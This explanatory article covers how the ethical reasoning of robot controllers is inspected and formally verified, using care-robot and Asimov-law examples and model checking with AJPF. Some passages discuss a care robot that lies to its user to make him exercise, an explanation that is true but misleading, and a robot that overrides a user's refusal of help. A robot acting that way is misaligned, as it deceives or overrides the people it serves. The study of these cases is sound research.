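# Inspecting and verifying the ethical reasoning of autonomous robot controllers

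## What a robot's ethical reasoning is and who needs to inspect it

A robot's ethical reasoning is the part of its decision-making that compares possible actions with rules or values concerning people, such as their safety, privacy, autonomy or dignity. Research on it belongs to machine ethics, a branch of artificial intelligence. According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017), the field is mainly concerned with how to build autonomous systems that uphold the values of the society around them. People can have their own motives for behaving well, but a machine's motive always comes from its designers, users and regulators, as Charisi and colleagues point out. All three groups want some assurance that the machine behaves as they intended. Inspection lets them see how a robot arrived at a choice, and verification checks its behaviour against stated requirements.

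The ALMI project (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction) equipped a prototype care robot, which has wheels and an arm, with software to help a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. In one scenario, the robot finds its user lying on the floor. It can call emergency support but first checks whether the user agrees, and the user refuses. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) uses this robot as its running example. Under the paper's initial rules, the refusal means that the robot must not call for the time being.

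Anyone examining that choice afterwards would want to know what the robot perceived (a person on the floor, and an answer that its speech recognition took for a no), which options it compared, and which rule decided between them. A fault at any of these points could leave an injured person without help. Depending on the fault, engineers would replace a poor speech recogniser, add a missing option such as asking again, or go back to the people who wrote the rule. Few households face the problem yet. The fall in ALMI's demonstration was simulated, and ABC News, in *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), called the helpful and lifelike home robot "still mostly a pipe dream", though some developers were getting closer.

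### Where the ethical choice sits

A robot's controller is the software that turns sensor data and goals into actions. *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes a three-level model that most controllers fit. The top level produces goals, such as fetching a beer from the fridge. The middle level breaks a goal into tasks, like moving to the fridge and opening the door. The lowest level turns each task into motor actions, such as moving forward or raising an arm.

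In the care case, calling and not calling are alternative tasks. The motor commands that carry out these tasks mean little to an ethicist, and a goal such as "look after the user" is too general to distinguish between them. Bremner and colleagues judge their own rules similarly and place an ethical layer between the task level and the motor level. An ethical layer is a separate part of the controller that checks proposed actions against ethical rules before the robot carries one out.

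Many machines behave acceptably without any such layer because their engineers designed the danger out. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, by the philosopher James Moor (2009), provides terms for the difference. An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, even a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, like a cash machine that must pay out the right amount or an aircraft that warns its pilot when the ground is near. Explicit ethical agents apply general principles or rules of conduct to the situation, so that they act "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". Full ethical agents, of which normal adult humans are the prime example, also have consciousness, intentionality and free will.

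One robot can belong to several of these kinds. If its arm physically cannot press hard enough to injure anyone, it is an implicit ethical agent in that respect, and an engineer can check the safeguard by showing that the arm cannot exceed its force limit. The rule about the user's assent makes the same robot an explicit ethical agent. Because the robot is physically able to act either way, an inspector has to find out how it chooses. Explicitly ethical systems do not set their own criteria of right and wrong, so, according to *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024), the developer or deployer is responsible for ensuring that the reasoning is ethical and needs some means of verifying it.

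### Verification, validation and testing

Engineers have long distinguished verification, which checks that a system meets its stated requirements, from validation, which checks that those requirements are the right ones for the people and setting concerned. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), an account of a draft transparency standard from the engineering body IEEE, phrases the two checks as "is this system right?" and "is this the right system?" Testing, which means running the system in chosen situations and watching what it does, can serve either check. Researchers in the field use these terms more loosely. For example, Bremner and colleagues ask for high standards of "validation" and name formal verification as the preferred form of it.

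The care robot shows how a system can pass verification and fail validation. Its first rule required it to call for support within four minutes of finding a person on the floor, unless the person did not assent. Suppose engineers prove that the robot always obeys this rule. If the user falls and loses consciousness, they cannot assent, so the exception applies and the robot never calls, even though it has followed the rule. Calinescu and colleagues found the problem by examining the rules against the robot's purpose, and they narrowed the exception to responsive users. The robot must now distinguish silence from refusal, which the original software recorded identically in a single entry for assent.

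People may resist a robot even if it follows well-chosen rules. In Moor's example, a machine is perfectly competent to choose someone's next meal, but she would probably, and justifiably, prefer to choose for herself. Charisi and colleagues also distinguish trust from ethics, and warn that the ethical theory that is easiest to program may not be the one society trusts most. Evidence on whether people accept a robot's conduct has to come from the people themselves.

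### Model checking and BDI agents

Testing can show that an autonomous robot has some desirable behaviours, but never that it has no undesirable ones, as Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*. A test samples only a few runs from the vast range of things the robot might do.

Model checking, the main alternative in work on ethical robots, automatically searches every possible execution of a model for one that breaks a stated property. The engineer describes the system in a logical language, as *M*, and writes a requirement, φ, usually in a temporal logic, a notation for stating what must happen always, eventually or within a certain time. If the search finds no violation, the result is written *M* ⊨ φ, meaning that every execution of *M* satisfies φ. If it finds one, the tool returns a counterexample, a step-by-step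 run from the starting state to the violation.

Calinescu and colleagues illustrate this with a flawed design for the care robot, in which the engineers had inadvertently let the robot finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The tool returned a run in which the user fell while the robot was fetching ingredients for a meal. The robot took more than four minutes to drop that task, get the user's assent and call for support. The same design normally responded to a fall at once, so a tester who staged falls only while the robot was idle would have missed the flaw.

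The guarantee covers only the model and the property. Fisher and colleagues call the method "garbage-in, garbage-out" because if the model leaves out the slow speech recogniser, the proof applies to a robot without one. Some tools reduce this gap by searching the actual program instead of a separate model, but this makes checking slower and more complex. Size is another obstacle. Charisi and colleagues consider fully formal verification unrealistic for complete, complex robots but feasible for their core parts, which is a strong reason to concentrate on the part of the controller that makes the high-level choices.

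Programmers often write that part as a BDI agent, a program whose choices take the form of rules over explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. The words are technical terms here. Beliefs are the program's stored information about its surroundings, which may be wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. The program runs in a cycle:

1. It reads new information from the sensors and updates its beliefs.
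2. It selects a rule whose conditions match its current beliefs and goals.
3. It carries out the rule, which may produce an action, change a belief or goal, or both, and then returns to the first step.

In the care case, the robot might add two beliefs in one pass through the cycle: that a person is on the floor and that they have declined help. The rule matching those beliefs forbids the call, so the robot does not make it. If the person then asks for help, the robot updates its belief about assent on the next pass, and a different rule applies.

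Describing a complicated machine in terms of its beliefs and reasons lets an inspector see why it acted as well as what it did. Fisher and colleagues remark that a thermostat could be described in the same way, but with no benefit. In their example, a car that breaks the speed limit may have a false belief about the limit, or it may believe that speeding briefly is the only way to avoid an accident. An observer at the roadside couldn't tell the two cases apart, but a certifier would want to treat them very differently. Rules that use a limited set of beliefs also suit model checking, which needs a finite space to search.

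### Transparency, explanation and the people who inspect

Only some people can use a file of rules and beliefs, so transparency is always relative to an audience. It is the degree to which a given group of people can get accurate information about how a robot decides. An explanation is an account of a particular choice in a form its audience can follow. The draft standard that Winfield and colleagues describe treats explainability as the part of transparency that non-experts can access, and requires all the information to be honest and relevant to the causes of the behaviour. The final version was published as IEEE 7001-2021. In *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the IEEE Standards Association offers it to designers and operators as a way to measure transparency, with graded levels for each audience.

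A robot can explain its decision and still be opaque. If a relative asked the care robot with the faulty rule why it had not called for help, it might answer that the user had not agreed to a call. That would be true, but it would conceal that the user never answered at all. Charisi and colleagues hold that when a system is very complex, any account simple enough for a human to follow must be partly inaccurate or "a complete lie". The danger is smaller for a short list of readable rules, but someone still has to choose what the explanation leaves out.

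The standard names five groups with an interest in inspection. Users need an easy way to learn what the robot does and why, so that they can predict what it will do and trust it the right amount. They may ask "why did you do that?" after the event or "what would you do if I fell down?" in advance. An answer in advance is more useful to someone who might want the robot to behave differently. Charisi and colleagues suggest that users of care robots could adjust some ethical settings themselves, for example to get more privacy, though they expect many to keep the defaults.

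Bystanders and the wider public need to know that they are dealing with a machine and what data it collects about them. For example, a camera that can detect a fall also films visitors. They need to understand the basics of how such robots work to take part in debate about which ones to permit.

Safety certifiers need documents showing how the manufacturer verified and validated the robot, starting with a technical specification. A more thorough assessment also requires the source code, the materials needed to repeat the tests and, if the system learns, details of where its training data came from. Accident investigators need to know the events leading up to the accident and, ideally, the robot's internal decision process during that time, which is available only if the robot recorded it.

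Lawyers and expert witnesses draw on all this material and must be able to interpret it for a court or an insurer. They may also look at the company, for instance at whether it carried out an ethical risk assessment. Charisi and colleagues foresee a conflict between the lawyer, who has to understand how the robot reaches an ethical decision, and the manufacturer, who may regard that process as its intellectual property.

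### Three properties to ask for

Bremner and colleagues say that a robot's ethical reasoning should be proactive, transparent and verifiable. They concede that a machine could reason about ethics without these properties, but argue that it would be less useful in the real world.

In earlier designs, the ethical layer could only veto what the rest of the controller proposed. But inaction can also do harm. If the care robot's task level proposes only fetching pasta, such a layer can stop the fetching but cannot make the robot call for help. The ethical layer should therefore be proactive, generating its own actions when the available ones would break an ethical rule. Bremner and colleagues take this idea from Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. Moor observes that this law might oblige robots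 to roam the world preventing harm, or lead them to interfere with many of their owners' plans because those plans carry some risk. If a user on the floor has clearly said no, a proactive robot is an improvement only if its rules also give weight to the refusal.

Bremner and colleagues argue that transparency lets people check for themselves that a robot's reasons agree with their own ethics, and helps investigators diagnose errors and engineers correct them. They argue for verifiability by analogy with safety. Society already demands rigorous checks of systems that can endanger life, and systems that can violate ethical principles deserve equally rigorous checks because those principles are fundamental to how a society judges itself and others. Most software would benefit from being transparent and verifiable, but they think the need is greater for robots that make ethical decisions, because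 acceptance depends on a robot both respecting people's values and being seen to do so.

Verification can show that a robot acts for the right reasons, meaning that its choice follows from its beliefs and goals in the way its rules require, but in an unpredictable world it cannot show that the robot always does the right thing. If the care robot mishears a faint "yes" as a "no", even a verified decision process will conclude, correctly given that belief, that it must not call. The result also depends on the rules. Bremner and colleagues verified their robot against Asimov's laws because the laws are simple and familiar. They acknowledge that the laws are not a viable code of ethics for machines.

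## How an ethical decision layer chooses an action

The first ethical layers worked as filters. Ronald Arkin and his group at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed an ethical governor for armed military robots. It sits between the robot's controller and its motors and weapons, and its constraints include prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and obligations from the orders for a particular mission. An attack can go ahead only if it breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation calls for it.

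In one simulated test, an uncrewed aircraft identified enemy soldiers at a funeral, within the zone where it had permission to fire. Its controller proposed an attack, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as cultural property. The governor could also change the weapon or the aiming point to reduce harm to civilians, but it could not start an action of its own. Arkin told Robohub that his group had since developed a version for health care, the "intervening Ethical Governor".

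A veto is enough when doing nothing is acceptable, as it usually is for a weapon, but not when someone will be harmed unless the robot acts. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) gives the hypothetical example of a robot and a person who are both heading for a hole in the ground. Each of the robot's four possible moves gets a danger score for the robot and another for the person, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). If the robot turns left or stands still, it scores 0 and the person, who falls in, scores 10. If it goes straight ahead, both score 10. If it turns right, it bumps into the person at low speed, which scores 4 for both but keeps the person out of the hole.

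A veto on every move that endangers the person would block all four moves, so the robot would stand still while the person fell. A narrower veto on collisions would also block the only move that helps, because that move is a collision.

### Predicting consequences before acting

To find the helpful move, the robot has to predict what will happen to the person under each option. Winfield and colleagues built a consequence engine to do this, a simulator within the control system that runs each possible action forward before the robot commits to one. The robot then applies a short rule to the results. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks from the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action least dangerous for the person, which in the example means turning right. Winfield had outlined the idea a year earlier in Robohub's *Ethical robots* (2013),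 where he conceded that a robot with such limited ethics "probably wouldn't satisfy an ethicist or moral philosopher".

The team tested the engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots, with a virtual hole 60 cm square. A second e-puck, which could not detect the hole, acted as a proxy for the human. The simulator ran on a laptop at about 600 times real speed, so every half second the engine could simulate about 30 actions, each for 10 seconds into the future. The robot intercepted the proxy human in every run.

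The team then added a second proxy human, with both proxies starting at the same distance from the hole. In 33 runs, the robot rescued one proxy in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14, although it had enough time to save one (Winfield, 2014, in a blog post also titled *Towards an Ethical Robot*). Videos of the failures showed the robot dithering. It started towards one proxy, then almost at once detected the danger to the other and changed course, and the delay let both reach the hole.

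The engine recalculated from scratch every half second without taking its previous choice into account, so a small change in the proxies' positions could reverse the decision. Chance played a large part in the successes. Slight differences in starting times and positions sometimes caused the engine to detect one danger first, and the robot was already on its way when the engine detected the other.

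Winfield and colleagues could have added a tie-breaking rule, but they thought it should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. A reader of the blog post quoted an answer from Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, in which a robot facing two equal harms chooses at random and then sticks to its choice. This rule would probably have saved someone in most of the 14 failed runs, though it would not settle who should be saved.

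### The four modules of the 2019 layer

The e-puck could rescue anyone only because its controller gave the engine a grid of points to move to, some of which lay in the proxy's path. This works in a small arena, but most settings have far too many possible actions to list. Rewriting the controller to include rescue actions would give up the main benefit of a separate ethical layer, which is that engineers can test the layer on its own. Bremner and colleagues therefore gave the layer its own planner. Their design has four modules, for simulation, planning, decision and recording.

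The simulation module predicts the result of each task that the controller proposes. Its model of the surroundings consists of a few fixed objects, which the experimenters have labelled safe or dangerous. Its model of the person rests on four assumptions:

1. The person walks in a straight line.
2. The person is heading for an object, which the module takes to be the one closest to the line of travel.
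3. The person does not know which objects are dangerous.
4. The person avoids collisions and stops on coming within half a metre of the robot.

The fourth assumption makes a rescue possible, since the robot can protect someone only by standing in their path. Under the first two, a person who is not moving has no predicted destination, so the layer treats them as safe. This would include the care robot's user lying on the floor after a fall. Bremner and colleagues require only that the models be accurate enough for the robot's setting, and a care robot would need a very different model of the person.

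For each task, the module outputs five numbers: the person's distance from danger, the robot's distance from danger, the robot's distance from its objective, how far the robot would walk, and how long it would wait for the person at a meeting point.

The planner module runs only when every task from the controller would leave the person closer to danger than a set threshold. It then adds three tasks, each of which sends the robot to a point on the person's predicted path. The first point is the earliest one the robot can reach in time to intercept the person, and the other two lie further along at equal intervals. The simulation module scores these tasks like any others. Keeping the number of added tasks small stops the layer from slowing the robot down. *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017), which describes the direct predecessor of this layer, also cites evidence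 that people consider no more than two or three alternative strategies at a time.

The decision module is a BDI agent written in Python. It calls the planner when necessary and selects the robot's task. Its rules follow the order of Asimov's three laws, with the person's safety first, obedience to human orders second and the robot's own safety third. Two tie-breakers rank below these. If the person is far from danger, the robot prefers the meeting point where it would wait longest, which leaves a margin for errors in the predicted paths. If the person is close to danger, it prefers the shortest walk, because a walking robot may fall over.

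The fourth module, an ethical black box, records the options, scores, beliefs and rules behind each choice for later investigation.

### Why the layer ranks the scores and does not add them

The earlier robots used a simple method to choose between tasks with several scores: they multiplied each score by a weight and added up the results. Vanderelst and Winfield combined the predicted outcomes for robot and person into a single measure of desirability. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) reports that the 2014 robot also chose the action with the highest weighted sum, although the original paper had presented its ethics as an if-then rule. An inspector who read only that rule would have learned what the designers intended, but not how the program chose an action.

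Bremner and colleagues accept that a single number is quick to compute and easy to tune. They abandoned it because people find it hard to see why one total beat another, and because arbitrary numbers can give a model checker an infinite space to search. Their decision module compares tasks on one measure at a time, beginning with the person's distance from danger. Each measure has a threshold for a good enough score, and the comparison of two tasks works as follows:

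- If both tasks are good enough, they tie, and the module moves on to the next measure.
- If only one is good enough, that task wins.
- If neither is good enough, the task with the better score wins.

For a distance from danger *d* and a threshold *θ*, the decision layer in effect ranks tasks with a larger min(*d*, *θ*) higher, so any distance beyond *θ* makes no difference. For the robot's distance from its objective, smaller is better, and this distance counts only when a human has ordered the robot to go there. Bremner and colleagues show in supplementary material that, as long as no two tasks have exactly equal scores, these comparisons cannot form a cycle, so there is always one best task.

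Suppose a person is walking towards a dangerous object, A, and has ordered the robot to go to a safe object, B. The thresholds below are those used in the experiments, but the distances are invented. For comparison, the last column gives a weighted sum that adds the two distances from danger and subtracts the distance to the objective, all with equal weight.

| Task | Person's distance from danger (good enough above 1.5 m) | Robot's distance from ordered objective (good enough below 0.5 m) | Robot's distance from danger (good enough above 1.5 m) | Equal-weight sum |
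|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Go to B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Intercept point 1 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Intercept point 2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Intercept point 3 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The controller proposes only A and B. Both leave the person less than 1.5 m from danger, so the planner adds the three intercept points. On the first measure, only points 1 and 2 are good enough, so the module eliminates the other three tasks. It treats points 1 and 2 as tied, even though point 1 keeps the person 30 cm further from danger. On the second measure, neither point is within 0.5 m of B, so the module chooses the closer one and the robot goes to point 2. The module never reaches the third measure, on which point 1 is better.

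The weighted sum selects B. The robot would obey its order and stay safe while the person walked to within half a metre of the dangerous object. Doubling the weight on the person's distance would correct this case, since point 1 would then score 3.0 and B 2.4, but the same weight might be too small in another situation. Under the priority order, once the danger to the person is past the threshold, no gain in obedience or in the robot's own safety can make up for leaving the person in greater danger.

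Dennis and colleagues point out that suitable weights can produce the same behaviour as the ordering, and that the 2014 robot's weights were chosen to do so. The main advantage of the ordering is that a reader can see it in the rules, rather than having to work out what the weights imply for every combination of scores.

Strict priority also has a drawback, because a small gain on a higher-ranked measure can outweigh any loss on a lower-ranked one. In the example, a gain of 20 cm towards the ordered objective outweighed a loss of 30 cm in the robot's own safety. This hardly matters if only a cheap robot is at risk, but it would matter more if engineers ranked privacy below safety in the same way, because a small improvement in safety could then justify any loss of privacy. The thresholds reduce this effect, since a measure stops counting once both tasks are good enough on it.

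The thresholds also affect the result directly, even when the rules stay the same. If the engineers raise the threshold for the person's danger from 1.5 m to 1.7 m, point 2 no longer passes and the robot goes to point 1. If they lower it to 1.2 m, point 3 also passes, and the robot chooses it because it is closest to B. The person then ends up 30 cm nearer to danger than under the original setting.

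### Five experiments with two robots

Bremner and colleagues tested the layer on two small humanoid NAO robots. One ran the ethical layer, and the other acted as a proxy for the human. The proxy walked at about 2 cm per second and the ethical robot at about 4 cm per second, which gave the ethical robot more opportunity to intercept the proxy. The arena measured 3 by 2.5 m, with the dangerous object A and the safe object B on the far side from the starting positions. Four cameras tracked the robots and objects 30 times a second, so the ethical robot did not have to locate them with its own sensors. The ethical layer re-evaluated its choice about once a second.

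| Condition | Set-up | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | The proxy stands still, and the robot's own objective is A | It went to B instead |
| Obedience | The proxy stands still and has ordered the robot to go to A | It went to A despite the danger |
| Save human | The proxy walks towards A, and the robot's own objective is B | It intercepted the proxy and then went to B |
| Save human and obey | The proxy walks towards A and has ordered the robot to go there too | It intercepted the proxy first and then went to A |
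| Save human with tie-breakers | As in "save human", with the two extra rules switched on | It intercepted the proxy closer to A and then went to B |

In the "save human" condition, two of the intercept points kept the proxy far enough from A, and the robot chose the one that was safer for itself. The simulation's walking times were inaccurate, so the robot met the proxy from the side rather than on its path. The rescue still worked because the layer kept updating its plan.

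In the last condition, the experimenters reduced both danger thresholds to 1 m so that the tie-breakers could take effect in the small arena. The robot then chose the second intercept point, where it could wait longer, and met the proxy directly on its path. This made the interception more dependable but let the proxy come closer to danger. A low-ranking rule and a change of threshold determined this trade-off, although whether it is a good one is an ethical question.

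For each condition, the paper reports one trial, which it describes as representative of several. These trials show that the layer can produce the behaviour its rules require, but not how often it does. The success rate matters because, in the e-puck experiments, a single run of the two-person dilemma could have ended with two rescues or with none.

### What the design leaves to the engineers

Using Asimov's laws as the test code limits what the experiments can show. The laws offer no way to choose between two people in equal danger, as Bremner and colleagues acknowledge, and all five conditions involved a single proxy human. The new layer also recalculates about once a second. Its thresholds stop some small changes in sensor readings from changing the choice, but nobody has shown that the layer would avoid the dithering seen in 2014.

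The laws also have the same order in every situation, with safety above obedience, so a care robot that followed this order would override its user's clear refusal whenever it predicted harm.

The planner works only for the demonstration. Stepping into someone's path helps a person who is walking into danger, but not someone who has taken the wrong medicine. Bremner and colleagues say that the method does not generalise well, and they suggest using machine learning to search a wider range of plans. Such a search needs a single score to optimise, so the engineers would have to find a formula that agrees with the priority order. This would bring back part of the problem they had removed from the decision module.

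Every measure must also produce a number so that the module can compare tasks. Distance from a dangerous object is easy to measure, but dignity and privacy are harder. Whoever invents a score for them makes an ethical judgement before the robot compares any tasks.

Setting the thresholds involves further judgements. Bremner and colleagues note that a high threshold for the robot's own danger would make it more likely to protect itself, and they argue that clear labels keep such effects open to inspection. But an inspector cannot tell from a label why the engineers chose a value. In most of the experiments, a robot counted as being in danger within 1 m of object A, and the threshold of 1.5 m included an allowance for errors in the simulation. The threshold therefore combined a judgement about acceptable risk with an estimate of prediction error. An inspector would want to know how much of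 the 1.5 m came from each, because better predictions would justify reducing only the allowance for error.

### Judging an action by several ethical theories

The 2019 layer applies one code of ethics and looks only at predicted outcomes. Many people also care about how an outcome comes about, for instance whether the robot deceived someone to achieve it. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, present a software library that judges the same action under several ethical principles. The programmer describes the situation as a network of causes and effects, assigns a value to each consequence and states which consequences the robot intends. HERA then tests each action against three principles:

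- The utilitarian principle permits an action only if no alternative has a higher total value.
- The Pareto principle permits an action unless some alternative is better in at least one respect and worse in none.
- The principle of double effect permits harm as a side effect of a good action, but never as a goal or as a means to the good result. The good must also outweigh the harm.

One test case involves a care robot whose user, Mr Smith, will not exercise. The robot falsely tells him that it will go to the junkyard unless it motivates him. In the model, the lie causes a false belief (value −1), which motivates him to exercise, and exercising makes him healthy (+5). If the robot does not lie, he stays unhealthy (−5).

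The utilitarian principle permits the lie, which has a total utility of 4, and forbids refraining, which has a total of −5. The principle of double effect forbids the lie because the false belief is the means by which the man becomes healthy. The Pareto principle permits both options because each is better in one respect and worse in another.

Lindner and colleagues give three reasons for keeping several principles. An action that passes all of them is likely to be acceptable to more people. When the principles give different verdicts, the robot can signal its uncertainty and ask a human. Designers can also give different robots different moral principles. HERA also shows an inspector which principle an action violates and why.

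However, it does not decide what to do when the principles conflict, and asking a human takes time that a robot may not have when someone is about to fall into a hole. The verdicts also depend on the programmer's model. In the example, the false belief has a value of −1, but Lindner and colleagues say the programmer could assign that value to the act of lying instead. The principle of double effect would still forbid the lie, but because the act itself is bad rather than because a bad consequence serves as the means.

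HERA's models also assume that each action has known consequences. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) addresses plans whose outcomes are probabilistic and people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Those responsible for the system can rank the theories or give them equal standing. The method then uses the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson's idea of hypothetical retrospection, which means judging a decision by imagining how it would look from each of its possible outcomes.

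The simplest example is a company that can either make a beauty product or research a drug with a 50% chance of saving lives. If it makes the beauty product, one can object afterwards that it gave up a foreseeable chance to save lives. If it tries the drug and fails, that objection does not apply, because the decision was the better one given what the company knew.

In general, an outcome is open to objection under a theory if another plan led to a better result and could have been expected in advance to do better. For each plan, the program adds up the probabilities of all such outcomes, counting each outcome once for each objection to it. The total is the plan's non-acceptability, and the program chooses the plan with the lowest total. If even that total is above zero, the situation is a moral dilemma.

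Kolker and colleagues tested this on an established problem. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and may die before his next delivery. He could steal some from his neighbour Carla, but she might then die. When Hal's and Carla's welfare ranked equally, the program chose theft, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. This value was above zero, probably because Hal might steal the insulin and die anyway.

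Hal had to stay at home when Carla's welfare ranked first, because any risk to her was impermissible. When his own welfare ranked first, any chance of saving him justified the risk to her. Adding a flat rule against stealing, ranked equally with the other two theories, raised the total to 0.237 but did not change the choice. With a rule that allowed theft with compensation, the total was 0.147 and Hal left as much money as he could, but that test also ranked Carla's welfare below his.

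A ranking between theories thus has the same force as the ranking of laws in the 2019 layer, and someone still has to choose it. Giving the theories equal standing avoids that choice, and the non-acceptability figure shows how contested the resulting plan is, which a strict order would hide. The drawback is that the number of possible histories the program must compare can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The program solved each version of the insulin problem in less than a tenth of a second, but that problem has only 286 combinations of situation and time step. Kolker and colleagues therefore recommend the current method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

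## Proving what the decision layer will choose

The NAO trials showed that the 2019 decision module could follow its ranking of Asimov's laws, but not that it always would. To settle this, Bremner and colleagues used Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), a model checker for BDI agents. Dennis explains in *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024* that AJPF extends NASA's Java PathFinder, which checks Java programs, to prove temporal-logic properties of agents. The decision module is a Python program, so the team first had to translate it.

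### Turning the rules into a searchable model

The check works as follows:

1. A parser converts the module's rules and comparison functions into Java data structures. It accepts only simple code. For example, the action part of a rule cannot contain loops or "if" statements.
2. A Java interpreter reproduces the cycle in which the module updates its beliefs and selects a rule.
3. A "verification environment" stands in for the rest of the robot. Whenever the module needs information, the environment supplies one of the possible answers. The person is either close to danger or not, and on each measure one task beats the other or the two tie.
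4. AJPF runs the module until it finishes or reaches a state that AJPF has already examined. It then goes back to the last answer, changes it and runs the module again, until it has tried every combination.
5. Throughout the search, AJPF tests the stated property and returns a counterexample if the property fails.

In one run, the environment might indicate that the person is close to danger, that task 1 is better for the person, that the tasks tie on the other two measures, and that task 2 needs a shorter walk. The module should choose task 1, because the person's safety ranks above walking distance. The environment supplies only the result of each comparison, not distances in metres, which keeps the number of possible inputs finite.

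Bremner and colleagues describe this as a kind of exhaustive testing. They applied it to the version of the module that has an order from a human, so that all three laws apply. Programmers who use the same Python library can reuse the translator and need only list the inputs and write the properties.

### The three laws as properties

Each property compares the chosen task, t₁, with one alternative, t₂. C(t₁) means that the robot believes t₁ is its current task. H(t₁, t₂) means that t₁ beats t₂ on the person's distance from danger, O(t₁, t₂) on distance from the ordered objective, and R(t₁, t₂) on the robot's own distance from danger. As before, two tasks tie on a measure if both are good enough on it. □ means "always" and ◊ means "eventually".

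| Law | Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| First | No alternative is better for the person | □(C(t₁) → ¬H(t₂, t₁)) |
| Second | If an alternative is better for obedience, it is worse for the person | □(C(t₁) ∧ O(t₂, t₁) → H(t₁, t₂)) |
| Third | If an alternative is better for the robot, it is worse for obedience or for the person | □(C(t₁) ∧ R(t₂, t₁) → O(t₁, t₂) ∨ H(t₁, t₂)) |

In the earlier example with five tasks, the robot went to intercept point 2 although point 1 was safer for the robot. The third property allows this because point 2 was closer to the ordered objective. Going to object B would have followed the order more closely, but it would have left the person in greater danger, so the second property holds too.

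These formulas follow Bremner and colleagues' explanations in words, but their accepted manuscript prints two of them differently. The manuscript's version of the first property swaps the two tasks, so the chosen task must *not* be better for the person than the alternative. The module would violate this whenever it chose a task because that task protected someone, and AJPF would return a counterexample.

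As printed, the third property swaps the person's danger with the robot's, so it applies only when the robot has chosen a task even though an alternative is better for the person. A correct module never makes that choice, so the formula would pass without testing the robot's own safety.

Bremner and colleagues report that all three properties passed, so for the first law AJPF must have checked something other than the printed formula. For the third law, an inspector would have to read their archived verification files to find out which version they used. It would also be useful to run each property on a deliberately faulty module. For example, a module that ignored the robot's safety would fail the correct third property but still pass the printed one.

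### Why a third task made the check so much longer

AJPF verified each of the three properties in under a minute on a desktop computer with two tasks, but the team stopped the search after a week with three.

The number of possible inputs grows quickly with the number of tasks. For one pair of tasks, each of the three main measures has three possible results, since either task can win or they can tie. Walking distance and waiting time each have two, because the environment does not allow ties on them. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 possible combinations of results for the pair. Three tasks form three pairs, so there are up to 108³ = 1,259,712 combinations. Five tasks form ten pairs, and 108¹⁰ is about 2 × 10²⁰. These figures are upper bounds on the comparison results that the environment can supply. AJPF counts states differently, but growth is the same kind of problem there.

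### When the robot chooses nothing

All three properties begin with the condition that the robot has chosen a task. A module that never chose anything would satisfy every one of them. Bremner and colleagues therefore also tested whether the robot eventually chooses one of its three tasks:

◊(C(t₁) ∨ C(t₂) ∨ C(t₃))

AJPF quickly found a counterexample. The environment generated the result of each comparison independently, so task 1 could beat task 2, task 2 could beat task 3, and task 3 could beat task 1. The module selects a task only if that task beats all the others, so in this case it selects none.

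Real distances cannot form such a circle. If point 1 keeps a person further from danger than point 2 does, and point 2 keeps them further away than point 3, then point 1 must also be better than point 3. An environment that can return any combination of answers is called unconstrained. It covers everything that could happen, but it also raises alarms about things that could not. Bremner and colleagues replaced it with a constrained environment, which makes two assumptions:

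- Each separate comparison is transitive, meaning that if task 1 beats task 2 and task 2 beats task 3, then task 1 beats task 3.
- The module's overall ranking is also transitive, and no two tasks can each beat the other.

The assumptions ruled out circular comparisons and shortened the search. Assuming only that each comparison is transitive reduces the upper bound for three tasks from 1,259,712 combinations to 246,924. AJPF then proved in about three days that the robot always chooses a task, and also verified the three laws.

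| Property | Two tasks, unconstrained (1,192 states) | Three tasks, constrained (1,708,076 states) |
|---|---|---|
| First law | 43 seconds | 64 hours 10 minutes |
| Second law | 48 seconds | 72 hours 33 minutes |
| Third law | 52 seconds | 76 hours 19 minutes |

The assumption about the overall ranking needs particular care because it concerns the module itself rather than the outside world. If a programming mistake had caused circular rankings, this assumption would have hidden it. The assumption therefore depends on the informal proofs by Bremner and colleagues that the comparisons cannot form a cycle. The basic reason is that comparing one measure at a time orders tasks much as a dictionary orders words, and such an order cannot be circular.

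The proofs don't cover exactly equal scores, a case that Bremner and colleagues leave to future work. If two tasks tied on every measure, including the last tie-breaker, neither would beat the other, so the robot would choose neither, even though either would be acceptable.

### From three tasks to five

In the rescue experiments, the module compared five tasks, two from the controller and three added by the planner. The largest proof covers three tasks. Bremner and colleagues consider this sufficient because the planner adds three tasks in a rescue, but their argument leaves out the controller's two, so it does not cover the experiments.

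A better argument is that the module selects a task only if it beats each of the others in a pairwise comparison, and that breaking any of the three laws involves only the chosen task and one alternative. If the module broke a law when choosing among five tasks, it would also break that law when choosing between those two tasks alone. The two-task check found no violations.

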